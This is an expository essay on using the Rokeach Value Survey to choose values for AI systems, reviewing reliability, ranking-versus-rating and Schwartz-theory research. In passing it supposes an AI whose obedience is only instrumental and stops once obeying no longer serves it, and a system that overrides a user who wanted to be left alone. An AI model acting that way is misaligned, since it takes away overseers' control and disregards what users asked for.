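# The Rokeach Value Survey as a way to find out which values people want in AI systems

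## What the Rokeach Value Survey asks, and what using it for AI assumes

The Rokeach Value Survey (RVS) is a questionnaire in which people rank values by how much each one guides their own lives. The social psychologist Milton Rokeach developed it at Michigan State University in the 1960s. It has two lists of 18 values each: what Rokeach called terminal values, which are end-states of life such as freedom and family security, and instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as being honest or obedient. Social scientists have used the survey widely to compare groups and track changes in what people care about.

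University of Maryland researchers Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024) later used the survey's 36 categories in *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines* to classify the values in AI systems that children had imagined. They suggested that designers of AI products could use the same categories. A fixed list with a long history is appealing because developers have to decide how an AI system should behave, and "act on human values" is too vague to train or test a system against. But Rokeach wrote his list to describe people, and people who fill in the survey answer a question about their own lives, not about AI systems.

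### What Rokeach meant by a value

Rokeach set out his theory in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Values* (1968) and at greater length in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). In the later book, he defined a value as "an enduring belief" that some mode of conduct or end-state of existence is "personally or socially preferable" to its opposite (quoted in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*).

Rokeach wanted psychologists to study values instead of attitudes. An attitude, in his terms, is a bundle of beliefs about one object or situation, such as a particular tax or politician. A value is a single belief that applies across objects and situations. In a paper for a Chicago conference in December 1970, he claimed that a person has "many thousands of attitudes" but "only several dozens of values", and that the values determine many or all of the attitudes, as well as behaviour. Much of the survey's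 promise for AI depends on this claim, because if it is right, a short survey can predict a person's views on a great many subjects, including ones that did not exist when Rokeach wrote the questions.

McLellan (1970), in *Values, Value Systems, and the Developmental Structure of Moral Judgment*, a master's thesis that Rokeach supervised, also draws on the 1968 book. People use a value as a standard to guide their own actions and to judge and justify themselves and others. Each person's values form two hierarchies, one terminal and one instrumental, and the survey measures the order within each. Almost everyone approves of honesty and freedom, so asking only whether people approve of a value would show little about how they differ.

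### The two lists and the ranking task

Rokeach gathered several hundred candidate values from about 130 people and the research literature, then cut them to 36. An early version of the survey, Form D, carries a 1967 copyright. *An Analysis of Change in Student Values During Graduate Social Work Education* (Blok, Brumback and colleagues, 1969) reprints it in full, including the short explanation of each value.

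| Terminal value | Gloss | Instrumental value | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comfortable life | a prosperous life | Ambitious | hard-working, aspiring |
| An exciting life | a stimulating, active life | Broadminded | open-minded |
| A sense of accomplishment | lasting contribution | Capable | competent, effective |
| A world at peace | free of war and conflict | Cheerful | lighthearted, joyful |
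| A world of beauty | beauty of nature and the arts | Clean | neat, tidy |
| Equality | brotherhood, equal opportunity for all | Courageous | standing up for your beliefs |
| Family security | taking care of loved ones | Forgiving | willing to pardon others |
| Freedom | independence, free choice | Helpful | working for the welfare of others |
| Happiness | contentedness | Honest | sincere, truthful |
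| Inner harmony | freedom from inner conflict | Imaginative | daring, creative |
| Mature love | sexual and spiritual intimacy | Independent | self-reliant, self-sufficient |
| National security | protection from attack | Intellectual | intelligent, reflective |
| Pleasure | an enjoyable, leisurely life | Logical | consistent, rational |
| Salvation | saved, eternal life | Loving | affectionate, tender |
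| Self-respect | self-esteem | Obedient | dutiful, respectful |
| Social recognition | respect, admiration | Polite | courteous, well-mannered |
| True friendship | close companionship | Responsible | dependable, reliable |
| Wisdom | a mature understanding of life | Self-controlled | restrained, self-disciplined |

In Form D, each value comes on a gummed label, and the labels are in alphabetical order. The respondent picks the value that matters most, peels off its label and pastes it in box 1, then picks the next for box 2, and so on down to box 18. The labels come off easily, so respondents can move them if they change their minds. Respondents are instructed to work slowly and carefully, and to judge each value by its importance "to YOU, as guiding principles in YOUR life". They then do the same with the other list.

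The box number is the score, so a low average means a high priority. When Blok and colleagues gave the survey to 31 second-year social work students and 14 of their teachers in 1969, "honest" came first among the instrumental values in both groups, with average ranks of 3.6 and 5.1. "Obedient" came last in both, at 16.3 and 17.3.

A complete ranking of 18 values gives 153 pairwise comparisons, so the two lists give 306, all between values on the same list. The survey can therefore show whether someone ranks honesty above obedience, but not whether they would lie to protect their family.

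Some versions of the Rokeach survey use a different procedure. In the University of Colorado's *Rokeach Values Survey*, a teaching handout, people tick their top five values in each list and rank only those, which settles 75 of the 153 comparisons between pairs of values in that list. It also has "health" where Form D has "happiness", and "loyal" where Form D has "cheerful". According to the handout, results might change with a different list of values. Anyone citing a group's Rokeach ranking therefore needs to check which version the group filled in.

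### Moral values and competence values

Rokeach further divided the instrumental values into moral values and competence values. In a 1969 article that McLellan quotes, he described moral values as modes of behaviour with an interpersonal focus, whose violation brings "pangs of conscience" or guilt. The University of Colorado handout contrasts dishonesty, which violates a moral value, with illogical behaviour, which goes against a person's sense of their own capability. The handout also divides the terminal values into personal ones, such as mature love, and social ones, such as equality.

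The distinction matters when the survey is applied to AI. "Capable" and "logical" describe almost any product that works, so a finding that people want capable, logical AI reveals little about their ethics. A finding that they want an honest system even if it is less obedient would reveal much more. Defining moral values by the guilt that follows from violating them works less well for AI. Whether or not an AI system can feel anything like guilt, a developer can only test its conduct, so the usable part of the definition is the interpersonal focus, which is whether the behaviour wrongs somebody.

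### "Terminal" and "instrumental" outside Rokeach's survey

Philosophers and AI researchers use "terminal" and "instrumental" differently from Rokeach. Philosophers distinguish ends, which a person values for their own sake, from means, which a person values for what they bring about. AI safety researchers apply this distinction to machines. A system pursues its terminal goals for their own sake and adopts instrumental goals, such as acquiring money or computing power, because they help it achieve the terminal ones. For Rokeach, a terminal value is a state of existence and an instrumental value is a mode of conduct, and a person may hold either for its own sake.

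Rokeach classes "obedient" as an instrumental value even if the obedience serves no further end. McLellan likewise reads the moral values as rules that hold as standards of right and wrong, apart from the consequences of following them. In AI safety writing, by contrast, a system with obedience as an instrumental goal obeys only as long as obeying helps it get something else, and safety researchers worry that it might stop when it no longer does. A reader who carried Rokeach's label over to AI safety would wrongly imply that the obedience depends on its usefulness.

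Rokeach's own wording partly explains why some researchers read instrumental values as means to terminal ones. His 1970 paper describes the two kinds of value as standards of "the means and ends of human existence". Blok and colleagues accordingly treated self-control as a means to a world at peace, and then wondered whether their students had ranked "helpful" as a goal in itself. *The Relationship of Forgiveness and Values with Meaning in Life* (Głaz, 2019), a study of 368 Polish students, still described instrumental values as the conduct by which people reach their terminal aims. The ranking task doesn't support that reading, because nothing in Form D ties a mode of conduct to an end-state, and respondents never say what they think their honesty or politeness is for.

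### How developers set a model's behaviour

An AI assistant runs on a model that developers first train to predict text. This doesn't give the model a settled way of behaving, so they train it further. Developers write principles for how the system should act and collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same request. In some versions, another AI model makes the comparisons, guided by the written principles. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then adjust the main model so that its answers earn higher scores, which makes the score the training objective.

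In this process, a list of values can shape the wording of the principles, the guidance for the people who compare answers, or the tests that developers run afterwards. Developers cannot feed a ranking of words directly into the reward model, because the model scores answers. Someone first has to decide which of two answers is more honest or more helpful, and by how much.

### Questionnaire, prompt and coding scheme

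Rokeach intended his inventory as a questionnaire in which people rank their own values. A developer could give it to a system's users, or to a sample of the public, and treat their rankings as evidence of what they care about.

Designers can also use the inventory to remind themselves of values they might overlook. Dwivedi and colleagues propose that product designers sketch imaginary AI systems with other stakeholders, match the ideas to Rokeach's values, reflect, and revise. The list is useful if it helps someone notice, for example, that a proposed home assistant does a lot for comfort and nothing for friendship, even if no one believes that the 36 items measure anything.

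In the Maryland studies, researchers used the inventory as a coding scheme, assigning its labels to things that other people had said or made. *Examining the Values Reflected by Children during AI Problem Formulation* (Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues, 2023) calls this use an "analytical lens". Two researchers labelled the children's drawings and talk separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Such a study records which values the researchers saw in which designs. Because the children didn't rank the values, it doesn't show their order of priority, which was the point of Rokeach's method. Research on the questionnaire therefore supports the coding scheme less than the shared name suggests, since evidence that people rank the 36 values consistently doesn't show that two researchers can recognise them in a drawing of a robot.

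### Four steps from a ranking to a machine

Suppose that a developer wants to go the whole way, from people's rankings to the training of an AI system. The argument then needs four things to be true:

1. The person has priorities stable enough to measure.
2. The words on the list capture those priorities.
3. Priorities for one's own life carry over to what one wants from a machine.
4. Someone can turn the result into an objective.

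Rokeach called values enduring, though he did not think they were fixed. In his research at Michigan State from 1966 onward, he tried to change them by making people aware of inconsistencies among their own values and attitudes. Events may also change people's values. The 31 social work students had also taken the survey in the spring of 1968, and in a year "equality" fell from first place to twelfth among them, with its average rank going from 4.7 to 11.6. Blok and colleagues suggest that the murder of Martin Luther King, about a month before the first survey, had pushed it up. The group was small, they ran no statistical test on this shift, and several other values hardly moved ("a sense of accomplishment" was sixth both times). Still, a system trained on the 1968 ranking would have had a rather different character from one trained on the 1969 ranking. The measurement studies cover how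 closely people's answers agree over shorter intervals.

People who take the survey may understand the same word differently or value it for different reasons. In 1969 the ranks for "self-controlled" ran from 3 to 18 among both the students and their teachers. Blok and colleagues suspected that people were reading the cue words differently, and noted that many had rushed the task to get out of class sooner. The spread alone does not prove this, since people who understood the word identically might still disagree about its importance. McLellan gives a clearer example with three imaginary people who all rank "honest" first. One fears a spanking, another does not want to disappoint family and friends, and the third thinks that social life depends on trust. They would probably behave differently where a lie was safe and pleased everyone. An AI system meets such cases all the time, so its developer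 may need to know why people chose a rank more than the rank itself.

The weakest of the four assumptions seems to be that the values people hold for their own lives are the ones they want in a machine. McLellan cites Barton's (1962) distinction between preferential values, which are a person's own goals, and normative values, which are the qualities by which the person judges himself or others. The two can differ, though McLellan concedes that they sometimes don't, and the survey's instructions clearly refer to the person's own life. The social workers ranked "obedient" last as a principle for themselves, but they may still have wanted an obedient computer. The Maryland researchers found obedience in six of the ten machines that children designed. People may well value being "independent" themselves but find independence alarming in a machine.

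Terminal values such as salvation and mature love are not things people want a chatbot to attain for itself. If the rankings of terminal values apply to AI at all, they describe what the system should help people attain, while the instrumental values describe how it should behave. The survey doesn't assign the two lists these roles, so a developer has to. It also doesn't specify whose family security the system should protect when it works for one person and affects another.

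Even a ranking that passed these tests would lack information that developers need to set a training objective. Ranks show the order of a person's values but not how much more one matters than another, so a person who cares intensely about honesty and mildly about everything else can produce the same list as one who is nearly indifferent among all 18. Developers need those differences in strength because training has to trade one quality against another. They also need a rule for cases where respondents disagree, and an account of what each value means for a particular answer. For example, a system that puts "helpful" above "obedient" might refuse a harmful order, or might override a user who only wanted to be left alone.

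Few of these requirements apply to a designer who uses the list to prompt discussion. The fourth doesn't apply at all, and for the second, the designer need only hope that the words start a useful conversation. So the evidence could support one use of the survey and count against another.

### The case for trying it

There are still decent reasons to try the survey. Engineers, designers, parents and children usually talk about values in different terms, and a list of values with short definitions gives them a shared vocabulary. Two teams that label their findings with Rokeach's categories can at least compare results.

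Ranking also has an advantage over the usual opinion question, which has people score each item separately. All 36 values are positive, so respondents scoring them separately might call every one very important. That wouldn't help a developer decide what the system should do when values conflict, since an honest answer can be impolite and being helpful can mean disobeying. Rokeach's method makes people choose, so it gives a definite answer about which of two values they put first, provided both are on the same list.

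*Values Theory and Research*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, calls Rokeach the most influential values researcher of the preceding three decades. Later inventories, including Shalom Schwartz's, built on his survey. But little of the research using the survey concerns technology. In the 2024 paper, Dwivedi and colleagues counted five computing papers in 40 years that had used it.

The argument most specific to AI is that other lists leave out some of what people value. Research on values in computing has concentrated on privacy, security and similar ethical concerns. Dwivedi and colleagues argue that debates and frameworks on AI often overlook family, comfort and inner harmony, which matter greatly to children and probably to most adults. Rokeach's list does present such values to developers, but its 36 values don't include privacy or transparency, which the ethics lists cover well.

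## Measurement studies with adults

A developer can rely on someone's ranking only if the person would give roughly the same ranking again and the words on the list mean what the developer takes them to mean. Psychologists have studied whether the survey meets these two requirements since the 1960s, mostly with university students. It meets both better for groups than for individuals.

### How closely two rankings agree

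To measure test-retest reliability, Rokeach gave the survey to the same people twice and compared each person's two rankings with Spearman's rho, a correlation for ranked data. Rho is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if the second reverses the first. The formula is rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of values and d is the number of places each value has moved. Suppose that someone ranks five values in January and again in February:

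| Value | January | February | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Helpful | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Polite | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Obedient | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/120, or .70. The correlation looks respectable even though "honest" has fallen from first place to third, behind "helpful" and "independent".

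When college students took Rokeach's survey twice, three weeks apart, their two rankings correlated at about .78 for the terminal values and .72 for the instrumental ones. School pupils' rankings agree less closely. With 18 values in each list, a rho of .78 corresponds to a typical shift of about three and a half places per value, and .72 to nearly four. By a standard approximation, about 32 of the 153 pairwise comparisons on the terminal list would reverse within the three weeks, and about 36 on the instrumental list. The instrumental list is less stable, but it describes conduct, which a developer would most want to know about.

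Earlier versions of the survey had lower retest reliability. Hollen's *The Stability of Values and Value Systems* (1967), a master's thesis that Rokeach supervised, studied two forms with only 12 values on each list. At Michigan State, 210 psychology students took the first form twice, seven weeks apart, and the median rho was .65 for both lists. Hollen calculated that rho would be .62 if all 12 values moved exactly three places, so the median student's rankings had shifted almost that much. Some students partly reversed their rankings (the lowest rho was −.34), while others hardly changed them. The leading rival questionnaire, the Study of Values, had a retest reliability of .88 after two months. It infers values from preferences among more concrete interests.

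Students ranked the values at the ends of their lists much more consistently than those in the middle. On the terminal list, the value a student had ranked first moved a median of 0.55 places, the sixth moved 2.52, and the last moved 0.33. Random reshuffling would produce the opposite pattern, because a value in first place can move as many as eleven places and one in sixth can move at most six. So people seem to know which values matter most and least to them, even if they more or less improvise the order in between.

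Hollen also asked a second group of students how committed they were to their order, how vague the values seemed, and how difficult and uncertain they had found the ranking. None of the answers predicted whose rankings would stay stable. A developer therefore couldn't use these questions to identify reliable respondents, though Hollen warned that noise in the rankings might have hidden a real relationship.

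Hollen suggests possible reasons why people with enduring values might rank them so inconsistently. One is that they may never have had to choose between many of the pairs. A person may go through life without wisdom ever conflicting with a world of beauty, and ranking the two together would then be like ranking vegetables and ice cream flavours on a single scale. Another is that people make real decisions in specific situations, where they can see what a value means, and the survey provides no situation.

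### One value, one person, one group

To measure how reliable the ranking of a single value is, such as freedom, researchers correlate the ranks that all respondents gave that value on the two occasions. *Values as Predictors of Religious Experience in the Lives of Seminary Students* (Głaz, 2016) reports Rokeach's results for 250 people, in which the coefficients for the terminal values ranged from .51 to .88.

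Suppose a value has a reliability of .51 and an average rank of 9, with ranks typically about five places from that average, and a person ranks it third. The best prediction for that person's retest is about sixth, because roughly half of the distance from the average was noise. In about two cases out of three, the new rank would fall between second and tenth. With a reliability of .88, the prediction would be close to fourth, give or take two or three places. A product that adjusted its behaviour to one user's rank for one of the less reliable values would mostly be responding to how that user felt on the day. "Salvation" is probably among the safer values to use, since its rank changed less than that of any other terminal value in Hollen's data, by a median of about half a place.

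Much of this noise cancels out in group averages. If each person's ranks shift at random by about three and a half places, the average rank of a value among 100 people shifts by only about a third of a place. Among the 31 social work students, the same random shifts would move the average by about 0.6 places. Their average rank for "equality" fell by almost seven places between 1968 and 1969, so unreliable answers alone can hardly explain the change.

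Hollen concluded that the scales were reliable enough to tell groups apart but not for research that correlates individuals' scores. The final 18-value lists are more reliable than the ones in that study, but their correlations of .78 and .72 are still below the .80 that Hollen gave as the usual standard for such research. Group differences often appear where one would expect them. When Głaz compared 50 seminary students and 50 physics students in Kraków, "salvation" was among the top four terminal values for the seminarians but not for the physics students, whose top four included "pleasure" and "a world at peace" instead.

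### Ranking against rating

Rokeach required people to rank the values, with no ties allowed. Many later researchers have instead had people rate each value on a scale from unimportant to very important, which changes what the scores mean.

Ranks don't show how strongly a person holds each value, and they also depend on each other. The 18 ranks always add up to 171, so 17 of them determine the last. If a person undergoes a religious conversion and moves "salvation" from eighteenth place to first, every other value drops one place, even if the person cares about family and friendship as much as before. Statisticians call such scores ipsative, and standard methods for finding patterns among scores give misleading results with them.

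Ratings avoid these problems, but they don't force respondents to choose between values. People also use scales differently, so someone who tends to give high ratings will seem to value everything more than someone who doesn't. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their scores. But this removes the absolute level of the ratings, which was one reason to use them, and makes the scores depend on each other much as ranks do.

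Alwin and Krosnick (1985), in *The measurement of values in surveys*, compared ranking with rating in the 1980 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The questions were about 13 qualities that parents might want in a child, such as honesty, good manners and obedience, rather than Rokeach's list. Some respondents, chosen at random, picked the three most desirable qualities and the most desirable of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. Others rated each quality on a five-point scale. In a working-paper version, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, which analysed the answers of 973 parents, the average orders from the two formats correlated at .966. Honesty came first in both.

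The two formats differed in how the values related to each other. In the rankings, parents who favoured self-direction (good judgement, curiosity, responsibility) tended to put conformity (obedience, manners, cleanliness) lower, so the two formed opposite ends of one dimension. In the ratings, they were separate factors with a correlation of .68, so parents who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. The working paper attributes this to some people's habit of rating everything highly. After the researchers separated out that habit statistically, the parents' education, occupation, income, race and religion explained 27% of the variation in the rated preference for self-direction over conformity, compared with 44% for the ranked preference.

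That difference matters for questions about AI, where obedience and independent judgement seem to conflict. Respondents can't rank both first, so a ranking question will always produce some conflict between them, while a rating question might show that people want plenty of both. Neither result would be false. Only ranking shows what people give up when they have to choose, but it can't show that many of them see no conflict, as rating could.

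Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, looked further at the people who rate everything alike. When they removed these respondents, analyses of the ratings gave results similar to those from rankings. They took this as a sign that ranking may be the better method, because it makes everyone distinguish between values, which only the more careful raters do unprompted.

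Other studies favour ratings. In a 1980 comparison by Rankin and Grube, covered in the working paper's review, rankings of Rokeach's own values were slightly more stable over time, but ratings were somewhat better at predicting other things about the respondents. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had participants rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues and judge the ethics of 74 kinds of behaviour. The researchers chose 36 links they expected to find, such as one between valuing honesty and condemning particular dishonest acts. Ratings predicted the attitudes and judgements better overall. The advantage tended to appear among people who gave many values similar ratings, which does not fit well with Krosnick and Alwin's view. If those people were avoiding the effort of choosing, forcing them to choose should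 have produced better data. Perhaps many of them value several things about equally and had to invent differences in order to rank them.

Alwin and Krosnick measured how well people's social position predicts their values, whereas Maio and colleagues measured how well people's values predict their opinions on particular cases, which is closer to what a developer needs. But the length of the list may also have affected the results. Ranking 42 values is much harder than ranking Rokeach's 18, which may have helped ratings in one study, while picking the best and worst of 13 is easier, which may have helped rankings in the other.

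If a researcher only wants the average order of values in a population, it hardly matters whether people rank the values or rate them. The working paper cites an estimate by Munson and McIntyre that ranking takes about three times as long as rating. The evidence leans towards ratings for predicting individuals' judgements, provided that the researcher checks for people who gave every value the same score. This weakens the argument that Rokeach's survey suits AI because it forces a choice between values.

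### Different readings of the same word

Some of the instability in people's answers may come from how the values are worded. Gibbins and Walker, in *Multiple interpretations of the rokeach value survey* (1993), gave 71 people several possible interpretations of each of the 18 terminal values and asked which ones they had in mind when they filled in the survey. The answers varied widely. For 17 of the 18 values, the interpretations fell into more than one group, so each of those phrases covered at least two ideas. Gibbins and Walker say the survey "measures each value quite badly" and doesn't deserve its popularity.

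Hollen's thesis suggests that explaining the words may not help. The first 12-value form listed the values without definitions, and the second added short definitions like those in the later survey. Retest reliability stayed about the same on the terminal list and fell significantly on the instrumental list. Five of the 12 instrumental values had also changed between the two forms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the definitions. But three of the five values that Rokeach's team removed had been the least stable on the list, so removing them should have raised reliability. Nearly all the values that appeared on both forms were also less stable with a definition.

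Hollen's post hoc explanation is that bare words let people read some values unfavourably. "Polite", for example, might suggest stiffness and so be easy to rank near the bottom. A flattering gloss such as "courteous, well-mannered" prevents that reading, leaving respondents with 12 attractive options that are harder to tell apart. If this is right, rankings seem precise partly because people are ranking slightly different things from the ones the researcher had in mind.

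A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't resolve ambiguity. If half the respondents take "obedient" to mean servile and half take it to mean law-abiding, the average rank describes neither group. A developer would need to find out which meaning respondents had in mind before writing an instruction based on the result, since a servile system and a law-abiding one would behave very differently when a user asked for something illegal.

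### Missing values and the search for a structure

Rokeach wanted his lists to cover the main human values with little overlap. Braithwaite and Law (1985), in *Structure of Human Values*, gave qualified support to this coverage. They found that it was weakest on physical well-being and individual rights, and that thriftiness and carefreeness were missing. The gap in individual rights is the most relevant to technology, because privacy would belong there. Braithwaite and Law also favoured ratings over rankings and recommended measuring each value with several questions, which would reduce the effect of any one ambiguous word. They proposed an alternative instrument along these lines.

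Researchers could more easily design several questions for each value if they knew which of the 36 values belong together. They usually look for such groups with factor analysis, in which they identify items whose scores rise and fall together and treat each group as a sign of an underlying factor. For instance, if people who score "polite" highly also score "obedient" highly, both may reflect a wish to conform.

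Researchers who applied factor analysis to Rokeach rankings faced a problem because the ranks depend on each other. Ranking one value high pushes others down, which creates negative correlations that have nothing to do with what people care about. *The Measurement of Values for Children* names Rokeach's own 1973 book among the works that used factor analysis on rankings anyway. The paper also describes a 1977 study in which Vinson and colleagues needed three times as many factors for ratings of Rokeach's values as for rankings of them. This suggests that the two formats measure different things, though Vinson's team did not account for the dependence either.

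Gibbins and Walker attribute the survey's apparent lack of structure to bad measurement. They argue that the values look independent because each one is measured so noisily that its correlations with the others disappear. The selection of items also contributed to the weak correlations, because Rokeach's team had removed synonyms and values that correlated highly with one another when choosing the early lists.

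Studies using other methods have found some structure in the values. In *The structure of terminal and instrumental values* (1975), Feather and Peay applied multidimensional scaling, which draws a map with similar items close together, to the rankings of students at two Australian institutions. They found the dimensions of the map fairly easy to interpret. In *The Rokeach Value Survey* (1995), Johnston had American college students sort the values into groups instead of ranking them, which avoids the dependence between ranks. He found two dimensions for both lists, one concerning individualism and achievement and the other collectivism and affiliation. In *The Factorial Validity of a Modified Rokeach Value Survey* (1980), Posner and Munson replaced the ranking with interval scales and found two distinct categories of value in samples of students, parents, businessmen and the general public.

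So the early failures probably reflect the limits of factor analysis on rankings more than the structure of people's values. But the studies still haven't produced one consistent set of factors that a developer could use in place of the 36 words. They used different populations and tasks, and a map of how students sort words by similarity needn't match how their priorities correlate.

### What Schwartz added

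Shalom Schwartz built on Rokeach's lists and theory and tried to add the structure they lacked. Rokeach had collected values and then removed duplicates, whereas Schwartz started by asking what purposes values serve. *Values* (Collinson, 1994), a New Zealand master's thesis that tested Schwartz's theory, lists the three requirements from which he derived it: people's biological needs, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Schwartz arrived at ten types of value, each with its own motivating goal, which fall into four wider groups.

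| Value type | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty and challenge | openness to change |
| Hedonism | pleasure | openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status and control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
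| Security | safety and stability | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | conservation |
| Tradition | respect for the customs of a culture or religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

The types form a circle. Neighbours, such as achievement and power, have compatible motives, while types on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. Rokeach described each person's hierarchy of values but had no general account of which values conflict. With Schwartz's circle, a researcher can predict that someone who ranks "independent" high will probably rank "obedient" low, because self-direction and conformity belong to opposing groups, and then check the prediction against the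 answers.

However, the circle describes motives within a person and doesn't cover every conflict that a developer has to settle. Honesty and kindness both fall under benevolence, so the theory gives no reason to expect them to conflict, but they do when an assistant has to tell a user that their novel is bad.

Schwartz's first questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, had 56 items and drew heavily on Rokeach's. The later Portrait Values Questionnaire avoids abstract nouns. Respondents read short descriptions of a person, such as someone who likes to be creative and do things in her own way, and rate how much that person is like them on a six-point scale. *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) contains Schwartz's proposal of 20 value items for the European Social Survey, a large cross-national survey that runs every two years and now includes a 21-item version. This version has two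 portraits for each value type except universalism, which has three, so no score depends on a single phrase. A revised theory divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

If Schwartz's ten types cover everything that matters to people, they should include all of Rokeach's values. De Wet, Wetzelhütter and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Testing the Relative Comprehensiveness of Schwartz's Ten Value Types* with 453 social science students in Austria, Nigeria and South Africa. The students answered both Rokeach's survey and the 21-item portrait questionnaire. To make the answers comparable, the researchers changed Rokeach's ranking to six-point ratings. They also dropped "salvation", because students without a Protestant background might struggle with it or suspect the researchers of promoting a worldview, so the test covered 35 of the 36 values.

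Separate factor analyses of each questionnaire gave six factors from Schwartz's portraits, six from Rokeach's terminal values and three from his instrumental values. A further analysis of these 15 factors together gave five broader ones. Three of the five combined factors from both questionnaires, one consisted only of Schwartz's factors, and one consisted only of Rokeach's. The main components of the Rokeach-only factor contained six values: self-respect, wisdom, broadminded, independent, imaginative and courageous. On this evidence, neither questionnaire covers everything the other measures.

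The result is weaker evidence against Schwartz's theory than it may seem. The short questionnaire has portraits of a creative person and of one who makes her own decisions, which mean almost the same as "imaginative" and "independent". Such similar items may end up in different factors because respondents rate a word in one case and compare themselves with a person in the other. De Wet and colleagues point out that the 56-item survey contains close equivalents of all six values, and they expect that a repeat with one of the longer questionnaires would probably accommodate them. They also describe their method as exploratory and their sample as too narrow to generalise from.

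After tests in 97 samples from 44 countries, Schwartz said there was no definitive answer to whether his ten value types were complete, though he could place virtually every value from local lists in one of them. But types this broad are of limited use for writing instructions. "Universalism" includes equality, tolerance and care for nature, so a developer would still have to go back to the specific values to say what a system should do.

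Schwartz's types also combine values from Rokeach's two lists. Self-direction, for example, includes freedom, a terminal value, and imagination, an instrumental one. When Collinson tested the 56 values on New Zealand student teachers, the data partly fitted Schwartz's structure and showed no division between terminal and instrumental values. There is little sign that people hold the two kinds of values as separate systems, though a developer can still give the two lists different roles.

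Schwartz's instruments have clear advantages over Rokeach's for measuring what adults care about, because they use several items per value and draw on a tested theory of how the values relate. Rokeach's survey has the advantage of plain, specific words, which may be why it still appeals to people who want to start a discussion or label a design. Both ask about the respondent's own life, so neither solves the problem of applying the answers to AI systems.

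### The self-confrontation experiments

If values guide conduct, as Rokeach claimed, changing someone's values should change what they do. In the late 1960s he tested this on students at Michigan State University, using a procedure he called self-confrontation.

All the students ranked the 18 terminal values. Those in the experimental group then saw a table of the average ranks from earlier Michigan State students, in which freedom came first and equality eleventh. The experimenter said that these students seemed to care much more about their own freedom than about other people's. A second table showed that students who had demonstrated for civil rights ranked equality far higher than those who did not sympathize with the demonstrations. The students compared the tables with their own rankings and said how satisfied they were with what they had learned about themselves. The control group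 saw no tables.

Rokeach expected the students to change if they noticed that their ranking conflicted with their idea of themselves as decent and fair-minded. He retested them three weeks, several months and more than a year later. Both freedom and equality had risen in the experimental group, and the change had lasted. To see whether behaviour had changed too, he arranged for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, to write to the students months after the session and invite them to join for a dollar. The letter did not mention the experiment. Students from the experimental group responded more than twice as often as those in the control group.

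A single session of under an hour, using a questionnaire and a few tables, had apparently affected what people did months later. This is the best evidence that the rankings are related to conduct, because the researchers changed the rankings and then observed what people did. Studies that only correlate values with behaviour can't rule out that something else, such as a religious upbringing, produces both.

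But the design can't separate the effects of the treatment's parts. The students received a ranking of their own values, information about their peers and a moral comment from an authority, all at once. The comment made it fairly clear which answer a good person would give, so the students might have ranked equality higher on the later surveys because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Their responses to the letter are less open to this objection, because they had no reason to connect it with the study. Even so, the new ranking might not have caused the new behaviour. The session could have made students feel guilty about civil rights, and the guilt could have affected the survey and the donation separately. Rokeach's best-known experiments also tried to raise equality and freedom at a time when civil rights were constantly in the news, so they don't show whether the same method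 would make people more polite or more logical.

Rokeach later took the method out of the classroom and tried it on television. *The Great American Values Test* (1984), by Sandra Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Joel Grube, describes a half-hour programme that stations in three neighbouring cities in Washington State broadcast simultaneously in 1979, while another city in the region served as a control. In the following months, organisations working against racism and sexism and for the environment wrote to residents to ask for money. People who had watched the programme without interruption gave more than people who had not watched it. But viewers chose whether to watch, and those who watched the whole programme may already have been more generous. The control city only partly solves this problem, because there was no way to tell which of its residents would have watched to the end.

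A developer who uses the survey to set up an AI system might well show people their results next to everyone else's, as many online questionnaires do, to keep users interested or let them correct their profile. In Rokeach's experiments, a comparison like this, together with a suggestive comment, was the treatment meant to change people's values. A developer who wants to know what people valued beforehand should therefore collect the whole ranking before showing any results, and should keep any revised ranking separate.

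## Questionnaire studies with children and adolescents

Rokeach chose his 36 values for adults, and most of the evidence on how reliably people rank them comes from university students. But the Maryland researchers applied the categories to the ideas of children aged 8 to 13. In the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers gave the survey to school pupils, and the results depended a good deal on age. For younger children, psychologists eventually replaced lists of words with pictures.

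### Form D in a Michigan school

McLellan wanted to know whether the survey works with school pupils. He recruited 78 boys from a small school near Lansing, Michigan, 26 each from grades 7, 9 and 11, with average ages of about 13, 15 and 17. Each boy took a vocabulary test and discussed four moral dilemmas in a private interview. The boys then filled in Form D in groups, and again three weeks later.

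The median correlation between a boy's two rankings was .712 for the terminal values and .673 for the instrumental ones, compared with .78 and .72 for college students tested over the same interval. The difference is small in practice, since a typical value moved about four places among the boys and only slightly less among the students. Rankings on both lists were more stable in each higher grade.

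McLellan expected boys with more mature moral reasoning to give more stable rankings, because someone who holds a value for his own reasons should change his mind less easily than someone who repeats what adults want to hear. They did, but they also tended to be older, and moral reasoning made no significant difference once he took age into account. He therefore suspected that reading ability, vocabulary and familiarity with the words explained why some rankings were less stable.

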